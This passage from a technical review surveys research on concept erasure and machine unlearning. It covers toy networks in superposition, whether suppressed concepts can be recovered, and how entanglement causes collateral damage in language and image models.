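How much removing B damages A through their shared representation depends strongly on the angle between their directions. At 120 degrees, projecting out B leaves A with three quarters of its squared length, and the slanted map needs to amplify inputs by only 15%. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so erasing one would remove only about 0.04% of the other's squared length. A wider layer would therefore reduce much of the damage to the fourteen bystander features in the test networks.

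Networks that learn their own feature directions don't always make two features near-opposite. In the sweep of 1,200 networks described earlier, even when A and B never occurred together, they formed an antipodal pair in less than half of the runs. Features that point in nearly the same direction are as hard to separate with a linear map as near-opposite ones, and a ReLU doesn't help.

Silencing B at the readout doesn't depend on the angle. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,500 networks with 15 values of ρ between 0 and -1. After training with the penalty, the average AUROC of B's output was 0.504 or 0.505 at every angle, but B's contribution stayed in the layer because the feature directions were fixed. At right angles, projecting out B is a better option because it removes B from the layer and leaves A intact.

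Concepts can also be hard to separate because they occur together. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays from a hospital where about 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. When they used LEACE to erase the tube from a medical image model's activations, the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network still reached 0.897, down from 0.918, so most of the information about collapsed lungs remained.

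Linear detectors perform worse because the edit must give images with and without tubes the same mean. A score that is higher for collapsed lungs will normally be higher on average for images with tubes, because more of them show a collapsed lung. To make the two averages equal, the edit has to distort the score, and collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one. SPLICE had the same problem, and its results for retrained linear detectors were within 0.009 of LEACE's.

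He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to make the means equal separately among images with a collapsed lung and among images without one. This raised the AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.865. Within those two groups, detectors could still find the tube about as well as after ordinary LEACE, with an average AUROC of about 0.77 for both versions.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders also give mixed results. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the answer. A person then read descriptions of 67 latents in the small language model Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random latents made no difference. But in a model of clinical recordings,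 Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues found age and disease so closely coupled that they couldn't suppress either without affecting the other.

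## Is a suppressed concept gone?

In the antipodal networks of the previous section, training with the penalty silenced B's output but left B's contribution in the activations. Samanta and colleagues then tried to restore detection by changing a single number, resetting B's bias to its value before suppression. Across 100 antipodal networks, this raised the average AUROC of B's output from 0.505 to 0.815.

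### A signal below the threshold

Suppose that B is the only active feature and has the value t. Before the ReLU, the score for B is

z_B = (V_B · W_B) t + b_B

The dot product was still positive in all 100 networks after suppression, so B still raised its own score, while A, which points the opposite way, lowered it. But the bias b_B had become negative enough to keep the score below zero, and the ReLU turns every negative score into zero, so these differences don't show in the output.

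A made-up example has a dot product of 1, a bias of -1.2 after suppression and an old bias of 0:

| Input | Score before the ReLU | Output after suppression | Output with the old bias | Absolute value of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, at 0.8 | -0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Nothing active | -1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A alone, at 0.8 | -2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The old bias adds 1.2 to every score, which lifts the input with B above zero. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so interference still limits detection. When Samanta and colleagues compared inputs containing only B with inputs containing only A, the restored output had an AUROC of 0.946. The AUROC was 0.840 when other features were also active.

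A detector with an AUROC of 0.815 can still miss most cases. Samanta and colleagues used separate inputs to set an alarm threshold so that about 1% of inputs without B would exceed it. The restored output exceeded that threshold for 35.5% of the inputs that contained B and 1.09% of those that didn't.

Most of the suppression came from the change in the bias. In a separate group of 30 networks, restoring the bias alone raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820, while restoring only the readout direction raised it to 0.557. Restoring both gave 0.853, the value before suppression. Anyone who can read the weights can compute z_B directly, even without the old bias, and the bias doesn't affect how z_B ranks inputs.

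The recovery also doesn't depend on A and B being opposite. Samanta and colleagues tested 15 angles between A and B, including a right angle, and restoring the bias gave an average AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817 at each one.

### Larger outputs can mislead

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which turns the negative scores into positive outputs. On inputs that contain B, this reduced the average squared error from 0.397 to 0.229, close to the 0.223 achieved by restoring the bias. Someone who tested only those inputs would think both changes had worked about equally well.

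In the last column of the example, the output is now larger for A alone than for B alone, and it is large even when nothing is active. In all 100 networks, the AUROC for telling B alone from A alone was exactly 0. On ordinary inputs it was 0.159. A test of recovery therefore has to include inputs without the concept.

An AUROC of 0.159 is also far from chance. Reversing the ranking would give 0.841, so the output still carries information about B, but with the wrong sign.

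The same problem arose when Samanta and colleagues suppressed one token in 15 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Raising the token's bias increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias increases its probability for every input, so this result doesn't show that the models had recovered the ability to tell when the token belongs.

The effect of suppression depends on the network's design. With GELU, a smooth activation function that doesn't cut all negative scores to zero, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007. The AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851, so the output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before. With an extra trainable layer before the readout, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring the readout direction as well gave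 0.688, which was still below the original value because the extra layer had changed too.

### When training on other outputs weakens B

In the experiments so far, the feature directions could not change during suppression. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the readout, the length of W_B fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing.

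The obvious suspect is the penalty on B's output. To test this, Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks that they had already suppressed with a fixed encoder, let the encoder change, and trained three copies of each on different parts of the loss:

| Further training | Length of W_B | AUROC of a linear probe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B in the inputs as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
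| The 15 other outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| Only B's output, including the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training on the other outputs almost eliminated B's direction, although that loss didn't include B's output. The penalty had little effect on the direction's length. In the third row, W_B can't change because B is never active, but the probe still gets worse because the other features' directions change.

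Samanta and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a theorem. Take a linear readout, and let a_i be the error of output i without any variation in B. Let ξ be the difference between B's value and its average. The average itself only shifts each output by a constant, which the biases can absorb. The error of output i with B is then

a_i + (V_i · W_B) ξ

Squaring this gives three terms:

a_i² + 2 a_i (V_i · W_B) ξ + (V_i · W_B)² ξ²

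If B is independent of the other features, ξ averages zero whatever their values are, so the middle term averages zero. With σ² for the variance of B and L_0 for the loss without the interference, the loss on the other outputs is

L = L_0 + (σ²/n) × sum over i ≠ B of (V_i · W_B)²

The second term is the loss from B's interference. It is zero only if W_B has length zero or is at right angles to every other readout direction. With fifteen readout directions in four dimensions, usually no direction meets the second condition. If the rest of the network stays fixed, small training steps exponentially shrink every part of W_B that affects the other outputs.

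The theorem holds only under strict conditions. If B is correlated with other features, it can help predict them, as "December" helps predict "Christmas", and training may keep some of its direction. With a ReLU readout, the formula holds only if B doesn't switch any of the other outputs on or off. In the experiment, the readout directions also changed during training. The formula explains why there is pressure on W_B, and the three training runs show that this pressure was strong enough in the full network.

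### What remains of B

B can remain detectable even when a linear probe performs at chance. Samanta and colleagues tested for it with a more flexible probe made of decision trees. Each tree splits the activations at a series of thresholds, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. After training on the other outputs had shrunk W_B to 0.0025, this probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression.

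Most of this signal seems to come from inputs in which all fifteen other features are zero. Each feature is active with probability 0.1, so this happens in 21% of inputs. The activations are then exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, however short W_B is. A detector that recognised only these two cases and guessed on all other inputs would have an AUROC of about 0.68.

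Noise would blur such small differences. Samanta and colleagues added random noise at a tenth of the activations' typical size, then suppressed the concept. With this noise, the tree probe's AUROC was 0.915 before suppression and 0.506, about chance, afterward. Language models' activations are unlikely to be exactly zero when a concept is absent, so this clue may not exist in them.

The result was less complete in 30 networks that had learned all their own feature directions. Suppression with a trainable encoder lowered the tree probe's score from 0.904 to 0.777 without noise, and from 0.753 to 0.585 with noise.

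### Concepts written as logical clauses

In these networks, each concept has its own output. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks in which several concepts share one output. The input is a list of true-or-false variables, and the network has to say whether at least one of several clauses is satisfied. Each clause stands for one concept, and a typical clause is "x_6 and x_10 and x_11 and x_15".

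Their method of finding the clauses comes from Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Suppose that neurons 4 and 10 both compute

ReLU(x_3 + x_6 - 1)

The clause "x_3 and x_6" is 1 if x_3 and x_6 are both true and 0 otherwise. In the table of first-layer weights, the columns for x_3 and x_6 have the same pattern, with positive entries in rows 4 and 10. A researcher can therefore find the clause by looking for matching columns, without running the network. Clauses can share some neurons, as long as their patterns don't overlap too much.

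In trained networks, the neurons that raise the final output encode the clauses in this way. Other neurons lower the output to prevent false positives, for example when several variables are true but belong to different clauses.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to remove a target clause:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause.
- The task vector method trains a copy to do better on the target clause, then changes the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction.
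- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

They tuned each method on one formula so that the network never detected the target clause but still detected the others as well as possible. They then trained the edited networks further and counted the epochs, or rounds of training, until a network detected the target clause in 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the median for formulas whose clauses have no variables in common:

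| Method of removal | Further training on the target clause | On the other clauses | On all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs failed | 9 epochs |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% of runs failed | 10 epochs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | All runs failed | All runs failed |

A run counted as a failure if it didn't reach 80% within 60 epochs. In the middle column, detection of the target often returned even though the new training data contained only other clauses. It returned more easily when clauses shared variables. The failure rate fell to 17% for gradient ascent and to zero for the task vector method, but stayed at 94% for distillation.

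Gradient ascent and the task vector method barely changed the weights that encode the clause. On average, the cosine distance from the original weights was below 0.02, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. For distillation, the distance was about 1, but this alone is weak evidence of deletion, because a new network could learn the same clause with different neurons and also have a distance that large.

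The recovery times are more informative, because the distilled network never trained on the target clause. It took 17 epochs to recover, which is roughly how long learning the clause from scratch takes. The network suppressed by gradient ascent took only 7, which suggests that much of the clause was still there. But the 80% criterion counts correct detections, not false alarms. A network that had become more likely to output "yes" for every input would also pass, as the absolute-value readout would in a test on inputs with B alone. Further training on the target clause is especially prone to this problem, because the right answer is "yes" for every input in those data.

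### Does recovery reverse the edit?

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the target's recovery after training on unrelated data. The edit may have been so slight that almost any change to the weights would undo it. Or clauses may be connected closely enough that training on some of them pushes the weights for the target back towards their original values.

To decide between these explanations, they looked at the weights from a clause's variables to each neuron. Let d_0 be the difference between these weights in the original and edited networks, and d_f the change during further training. They split d_f into a part parallel to d_0 and a part at right angles to it, then calculated

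parallel fraction = (length of the parallel part) / (length of d_f)

After removal by the task vector method, the average fraction for the target clauses was between 0.97 and 1.00. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence that recovery reverses the edit.

It is good evidence against random drift, because the clauses had four to eight variables, and a random direction in a space of that size would give an average fraction of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The evidence for reversal is weaker, because the retained clauses had fractions of 0.91 to 1.00 even though the networks had kept the ability to detect them. The measure also ignores sign, so a fraction of 1 could mean that training moved the weights straight back or further in the direction of the edit.

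There is a simpler explanation for the high values. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so training tends to change their weights to a given neuron by similar amounts. With four variables, both the edit and the later training would roughly follow the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), forwards or backwards. The fraction would be close to 1 for every clause, whether or not the later training had reversed the edit.

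The results for gradient ascent with shared variables fit the reversal account better. After further training on unrelated clauses, the target clauses had an average fraction of 0.98, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for the retained clauses. A signed measure would settle the question more directly by showing how much of the edit the later training undid.

Training on other concepts brought the target back in the clause experiments, but it weakened B in the networks of Samanta and colleagues. The training data may explain the difference. B still appeared in the inputs, so it kept interfering with the other outputs. When B was always zero, W_B kept its full length. The unrelated data in the clause experiments also left out examples of the target clause, so there was little pressure to remove what remained of it. All clauses shared one output, so raising that output for the others could also lift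 the target over the threshold.

### Forgotten classes in image models

In larger networks, researchers have to test for suppression less directly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, compared twelve ways of making an image classifier forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find latents specific to that class. For each of these latents, they then replaced the value in the unlearned model with

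unlearned value + 10 × (original value - unlearned value)

A class counted as suppressed if the rest of the network then recognised it again. With eight of the twelve methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% for at least one of the three layers tested, on both image collections. Only resetting whole layers gave 0% accuracy for every layer on both collections.

A high score on this test shows that the later layers can still use the signal. It doesn't show that the information was still in the edited layer, because the test puts information from the original model back in. The test also changes latents most where the two models differ most. If a latent had the value 1 in the original and 0 after unlearning, the test sets it to 10, but it leaves an unchanged latent at its original value. Resetting the later layers could produce a score of zero even if earlier layers still represented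 the class.

Jang and colleagues retrained a model without any bird pictures, yet its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 99.6% in the test. They attribute this to the model's starting point, a network that had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection of pictures. That is plausible, but it means the test doesn't show whether a model's knowledge came from the forget set or from earlier training.

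Retraining from random weights without the forgotten class gives a cleaner comparison. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) did this for a smaller image classifier in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. With ten classes, their measure of how well the forgotten class can be recovered from the activations was about 52 percentage points higher after unlearning than in the retrained network. With 100 classes the gap was small, because the retrained network could also represent the forgotten class fairly well without having seen it.

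Habbati and colleagues also varied which weights the unlearning method could change. Choosing the weights that seemed most relevant to the class being forgotten worked no better than choosing the same number at random or changing all of them. About 92% of the squared gradient, a measure of how strongly training acts to change the weights, was already in the last layers. When they forced the changes into earlier layers, a linear probe could still separate the forgotten class from the others.

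### Forgotten facts in language models

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression in language models with about 3 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of a forgotten answer's probability to estimate how much the neuron raises or lowers that probability. If unlearning deleted a fact, the neurons that support the answer should lose influence. With most methods, opposing neurons gained more influence than supporting neurons lost. This resembles the toy network, in which a negative bias held down a score that B could still raise.

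Suppression can also go too far and leave a detectable trace. Yang and colleagues measured how often the middle layers of an unlearned model favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. Chance would be 50%, but for one common method the figure was about 20% in some layers. Someone who knew this could usually find the right answer by choosing the one the layer favours less, just as reversing the absolute-value output would detect B. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a similar excess in its controlled tests. Methods that only lower the probability of the forgotten text made it much less likely than in a reference model. At the same level of forgetting, they ended up about twice as far from that reference as methods that aim to restore the earlier predictions.

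Yang and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. In Llama 3.2, accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68% for six existing methods, but to only 15% for their own method, which penalises growth in the opposing influences. However, each question had three possible answers, and they had left out questions that the unlearned model answered correctly by chance, so random changes in its answers could raise accuracy to about 33%. Only scores above that clearly indicate recovered knowledge. Training Llama 3.2 on ordinary instructions instead raised accuracy to between 14% and 33%, which guessing could explain.

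In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a model receives many removal requests in a row. They applied gradient ascent at three strengths to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, then briefly retrained it on the forget set. They also measured drift, which is how far the average activations move along the two directions in which the original activations vary most, averaged over layers.

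| Strength of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Retain-set accuracy after unlearning | Drift | Forget-set accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 | – |
| Low | 16.8% | 14.4% | 10 | 80.8% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 6.2% | 12 | 80.0% |
| High | About 0% | 0% | 133 | 2.1% |

Low accuracy after unlearning was a poor predictor of whether the knowledge would return, but drift distinguished the recoverable cases from the last one. In that last case, however, the model had also lost the knowledge it was meant to keep, so the result is closer to destroying the model than to deleting a concept. The drift scale also varies between models. Qwen3-14B recovered after a drift of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to recover after 34.

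In one Yi-6B model whose accuracy had dropped to 0% after unlearning, rephrasing the questions, adding examples to the prompt and compressing the weights all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Brief retraining on the forget set raised it to 78%. Suppressed knowledge can therefore fail to appear under every prompt a tester tries and still be easy to restore. Training on the same amount of unrelated text also raised accuracy to 66%, but this result is harder to interpret because the unlearning had damaged the model's general abilities. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, and a working language model could probably predict some of that text without having trained on it.

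Xu and colleagues did find cases that looked like lasting, targeted forgetting. In one, changing only the weights that seemed most influential reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on the retain set. Retraining on half the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9%. They call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible" because they retrained without the forget set, which made recovery harder. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance.

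Studies that directly read a model's internal state disagree about what unlearning leaves behind. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer to write out the forgotten answers, then tested it on held-out questions. The decoder recovered much of the content, even where a model could fail every multiple-choice question. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a readout of the model's knowledge fell to the same level as for facts the model had never known. The paper counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it back, and accepts that light further training can restore some of it. Both results could be correct, since one readout can fall to chance while another still works, as happened with the linear and tree probes for B.

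## Does entanglement make unlearning more costly in larger models?

In the toy networks, removing feature B could damage feature A because both lay along the same axis. For language models and image generators, researchers use "entanglement" more loosely, to mean any structure shared between the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. This sharing can have two different causes.

### Lack of room and shared content

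Two unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, may overlap because a layer has too few dimensions to keep them apart. This overlap would disappear if the layer had enough dimensions.

Two subjects may also share content. For example, a model needs some chemistry to explain photosynthesis, which is a topic in biology. A wider layer wouldn't remove this connection, because the knowledge belongs to both subjects.

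Shared content can also let a model recover what was removed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model that has lost a specific route to a dangerous chemical may work it out again from the harmless chemistry it kept. Removing the harmless chemistry too would hurt legitimate users. This problem doesn't arise when unrelated concepts, such as algebra and marine biology, overlap only for lack of room, because the model can't derive one from the other.

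### Separating biology during training

To test whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, researchers need models that learned from the same data but differ in how entangled they are. Earlier studies changed the data or the unlearning algorithm instead. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens). They chose biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, as the subject to forget. They treated medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent subjects and everything else as knowledge to retain.

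They separated biology from the rest with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had developed for removing knowledge by deleting part of a network. Wybitul and colleagues deleted nothing and used only the training procedure:

1. In each of the 16 layers, reserve a small part of the network for biology: 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.
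2. For a biology article, run the network as usual and compute the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Then set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserved part, so that only the reserved part learns from the article.
3. For a random tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved part off before running the network. The rest of the network must learn to manage without it.
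4. For all remaining articles, train the whole network normally.

The six models used this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, and ordinary training before that. Spreading the masked steps evenly would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages, because of absorption. Once the reserved part begins to specialise, it also picks up what the network learns from unlabelled biology text. Shilov and colleagues saw this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Even with the masking switched off, Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, relative to their size.

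To check that the procedure worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over each test article and rescaled the result to length 1. Each subject then forms a cloud of points. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation, so it also picks up differences in shape.
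- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one cloud's points would have to move to match the other's, averaged over 512 random directions.

All three showed biology moving away from the retained subjects as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The adjacent and retained subjects also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption here too, because articles on medicine contain a lot of biology.

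### What the separation saved

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with four to six settings per method and five runs per setting. For each method, they compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the correct next token has then fallen by a third. The table compares the damage in the most separated models with the damage in the model trained without masking:

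| Method | What it does | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains the model to do worse on biology and better on retained text | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes one layer's activations for biology towards random directions and holds those for retained text in place | About a quarter | No clear difference |
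| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on retained text while pushing the weights far from their old values | About three quarters | Somewhat lower |

The results are clearest for gradient ascent. Models with at least 60% masking formed one group, and the others formed a second group that was more easily damaged, matching the jump in the separation measures. With weight divergence, the error bars overlap. Separating biology may have helped less with this method because it never uses the biology text, so it doesn't target biology in particular.

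The result for RMU is less clear. The model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, although it scored as entangled on the separation measures. The damage to retained text was also tiny in every model, about a hundredth of the damage from weight divergence. RMU works on the activations of layer 7, whereas the separation measures use only the final layer.

All six models had the same data and unlearning methods, so these can't explain the differences. But as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the masking changed more than entanglement. It concentrated biology in a small set of weights and trained the rest of the network to work without them. Unlearning may therefore have done less harm because it damaged weights the model hardly used for other subjects. That explanation is about where the model stores biology, which researchers usually distinguish from how much biology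 shares with other subjects.

The experiment also shows that shared content in the data doesn't determine how much unlearning harms other knowledge. All six models were trained on the same articles, with the same connections between biology and chemistry. A masked model may store some of the shared knowledge both in the reserved part and outside it, so that removing one copy leaves the other.

It is weaker evidence about superposition, because the three measures compare whole fields rather than individual features. They can even be wrong about the toy models' hardest case. Two subjects at right angles would have points 1.41 apart, while two in exactly opposite directions would have points 2 apart. The measures would therefore rate the opposite pair as better separated, even though erasing the axis of one would erase the other. The study thus measures a mixture of both kinds of entanglement.

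### Removing horses from an image generator

Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make version 1.4 forget horses. After unlearning with a method called ESD, the model stopped drawing horses when the prompt asked for them, but still drew them when the prompt mentioned things like jockeys and racetracks. A more aggressive method, STEREO, suppressed these horses too, but spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras.

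They tested thirteen methods on five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. A classifier judged what each picture showed. These are the averages for some of the methods, with the last column relative to the original model:

| Method | Target gone when the prompt names it | Target still appears from context | Neighbouring concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
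| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods, including three designed to protect other concepts, scored both above 90% in the first column and above 80% in the last. But SLD stopped indirect prompts better than STEREO did while preserving three times as many neighbours, so much of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

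To measure entanglement, Wang and colleagues recorded the activations for many prompts at one layer. They counted a horse prompt, for example, as overlapping if its activations were at least as close to those of some neighbouring concept as two horse prompts typically are to each other. The share of overlapping prompts was 27% for castles, 77% for cats, 81% for horses, 82% for bears and 89% for dogs. STEREO's preservation of neighbouring concepts fell in the same order, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs.

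This is mostly entanglement through shared content, since horses and donkeys look alike and appear in similar settings. Some concepts share content by definition. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and after dogs are removed from a model, it shouldn't be able to draw a labrador. For "horse", mares alone produce an overlap of 78%. Adding ponies raises it to 81%, and the other five neighbours add nothing. Some of the measured damage is therefore successful removal, and the harm to donkeys and zebras is better evidence of unintended damage.

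The pattern was weaker for five further targets, including snakes, trees and cars. As the overlap rose from 37% to 83%, the average share of neighbours preserved by four methods fell only from 65% to 59%.

Wang and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ (1 - ε) / L

Here κ is the overlapping share, ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and γ is how far the activations for other concepts move on average. L is the maximum rate at which the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. If a prompt that always produced a horse now does so with probability at most ε, its activations must have moved by at least (1 - ε)/L. The argument is that if other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region, their activations must move too.

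The last step is the weak one because it assumes that erasing horses moves every prompt in the horse region, including donkey prompts that never produce a horse. A more selective edit might move only the horse prompts. The limit also applies to an average over all other concepts, most of which may be far from horses. The tested methods did disturb neighbouring concepts. One of them, TRUST, moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbours and 3.1 for unrelated concepts. But these results don't rule out a more selective method.

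Overlap depends on the model as well as the subject. In the newer model SDXL, castles overlapped with their neighbours more than cats did, whereas in the older model cats overlapped more. When Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase concepts from SDXL, it preserved 91% of the neighbours for cats, 85% for castles and 77% for dogs. Again, concepts with more overlap had fewer neighbours preserved, but this evidence is only suggestive because it covers three concepts and one method.

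### Do related topics suffer most?

If language models arranged their features as the toy models do, removing a concept should often damage concepts that rarely appear alongside it. For example, removing the concept of anthrax might harm knowledge of medieval poetry more than knowledge of vaccines.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3 8B from which eight methods had removed hazardous biology. It took 584 topics from a standard set of questions about that subject, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. With all eight methods, average accuracy fell more on topics close to the target than on distant ones. The benchmark relates damage to how similar a topic is to the target but doesn't examine the model's activations, so it can't show directly which kind of entanglement is responsible.

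*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise reports that retained examples strongly correlated with the forget set are the most vulnerable to unlearning. Its method first removes the target while preserving performance on less related data, then restores performance on the closely related data.

Shared content easily explains this pattern. A model that loses facts about anthrax bacteria will also do worse on questions about related bacteria that depend on those facts. Superposition could also contribute, because related words clustered together when Prieto and colleagues compressed real text into few dimensions. The prediction about unrelated neighbours comes from toy models with much simpler correlations.

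Averages can also hide damage to unrelated topics. If removing anthrax wiped out one unrelated topic in a hundred, average accuracy on unrelated topics would fall by less than one percentage point, which would be easy to miss. Some methods did lower accuracy even on distant topics, but this isn't clear evidence of superposition either. Those methods removed the whole field at once, so an article far from one target could be close to another. On average, each question appears at nearly eight different distances.

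Accuracy fell much more on the original hazardous questions than on new questions about their closest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. If so, removing the concepts thoroughly would do more damage than the experiment shows.

### Overlap between entities with little in common

Finding overlap that doesn't follow subject matter requires looking inside the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* for people, companies, medical terms and other entities in the Llama and Qwen model families. They put each name into the same set of sentences, recorded the activations at the name in every layer and averaged them over the sentences. They then rescaled the activations to keep a few directions from dominating, and counted two entities as overlapping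 if the cosine similarity between their activations reached 0.9 in at least one layer.

The names in the 10,078 overlapping pairs they examined shared little spelling, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their similarity in meaning, according to a separate language model, was a moderate 0.66 on the same scale. These results fit the explanation that concepts overlap for lack of room better than the other studies' results do, though the meaning score is hard to interpret without a figure for random pairs.

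The overlap also depends heavily on context. For 30 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine was 0.9996 when the input was only the names, but 0.26 when it was questions about them. Pairs made with unrelated entities scored about 0.13 on the questions. A nearly perfect match between dissimilar names may partly reflect how the model processes any short text, rather than the information it stores about the two entities.

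Whatever its source, the overlap made it hard to remove one entity while protecting another. Li and colleagues designed a defence that first checks which protected entities overlap with those to be removed. After unlearning, it retrains the model on the protected entities and pushes the overlapping activations apart. It leaves out the part of each update that would also bring back the removed entities.

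In one test on Llama with general facts, the score for protected entities fell from 0.84 to 0.49 during unlearning, and the defence raised it to 0.74. But the score for the removed entities also rose, from 0.29 to 0.59, regaining more than half of what it had lost. In the six Qwen settings, the score for the removed entities recovered much less, and in two it fell slightly. The defence therefore reduces the damage to protected entities, but sometimes by undoing part of the removal.

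Unlearning personal data can cause another kind of spillover. *PrivUn* (2026) found that forgetting one person's details affects other people's, but that the effect doesn't follow explicit relationships such as social networks. When the forget set contained only 5% of the data from the energy company Enron, one type of attack recovered less than 1% of both the forgotten and the associated data. Overlapping features could explain this, or unlearning could have taught the model to stop giving out personal details in general, which would affect everyone in the data whether or not their features overlapped.

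### Does the cost change with size?

Wybitul and colleagues trained all their models at one size, so their results don't show whether entanglement matters more or less as models grow. Entanglement from lack of room should cause less damage in larger models, because random directions overlap less in wider layers, unless the larger model uses the extra room for more features. Entanglement from shared content has no such reason to become less damaging, because biology depends on chemistry in a model of any size.

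Rinberg and colleagues tested one unlearning method, ELM, on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In all four, accuracy fell near the target subject and recovered with distance from it in nearly the same way. This is easier to explain if the damage comes from content that subjects share than if it comes from a model's lack of room to store them separately. But the method may also be the reason, because ELM trains a model to imitate one that knows nothing about the target, which may push models of different sizes towards similar answers. Rinberg and colleagues attribute the way accuracy changes with distance mainly to the unlearning method.

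## Can a concept be separated so that it can be removed?

In the antipodal networks, erasing feature B also erased A because both lay on one axis. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: training models without it, working out the overlapping directions of an ordinary model after training, or training a model with less superposition so that its directions are easier to find. They wanted a complete list of a model's features, which would help show that the model never does certain things. Removing one concept only requires that concept to be separate from the rest, so later researchers have also tried to separate a single concept during training.

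### Models without superposition

In toy models, Elhage and colleagues could get rid of superposition by adding a penalty on the activations to the loss:

λ (|h_1| + ... + |h_m|)

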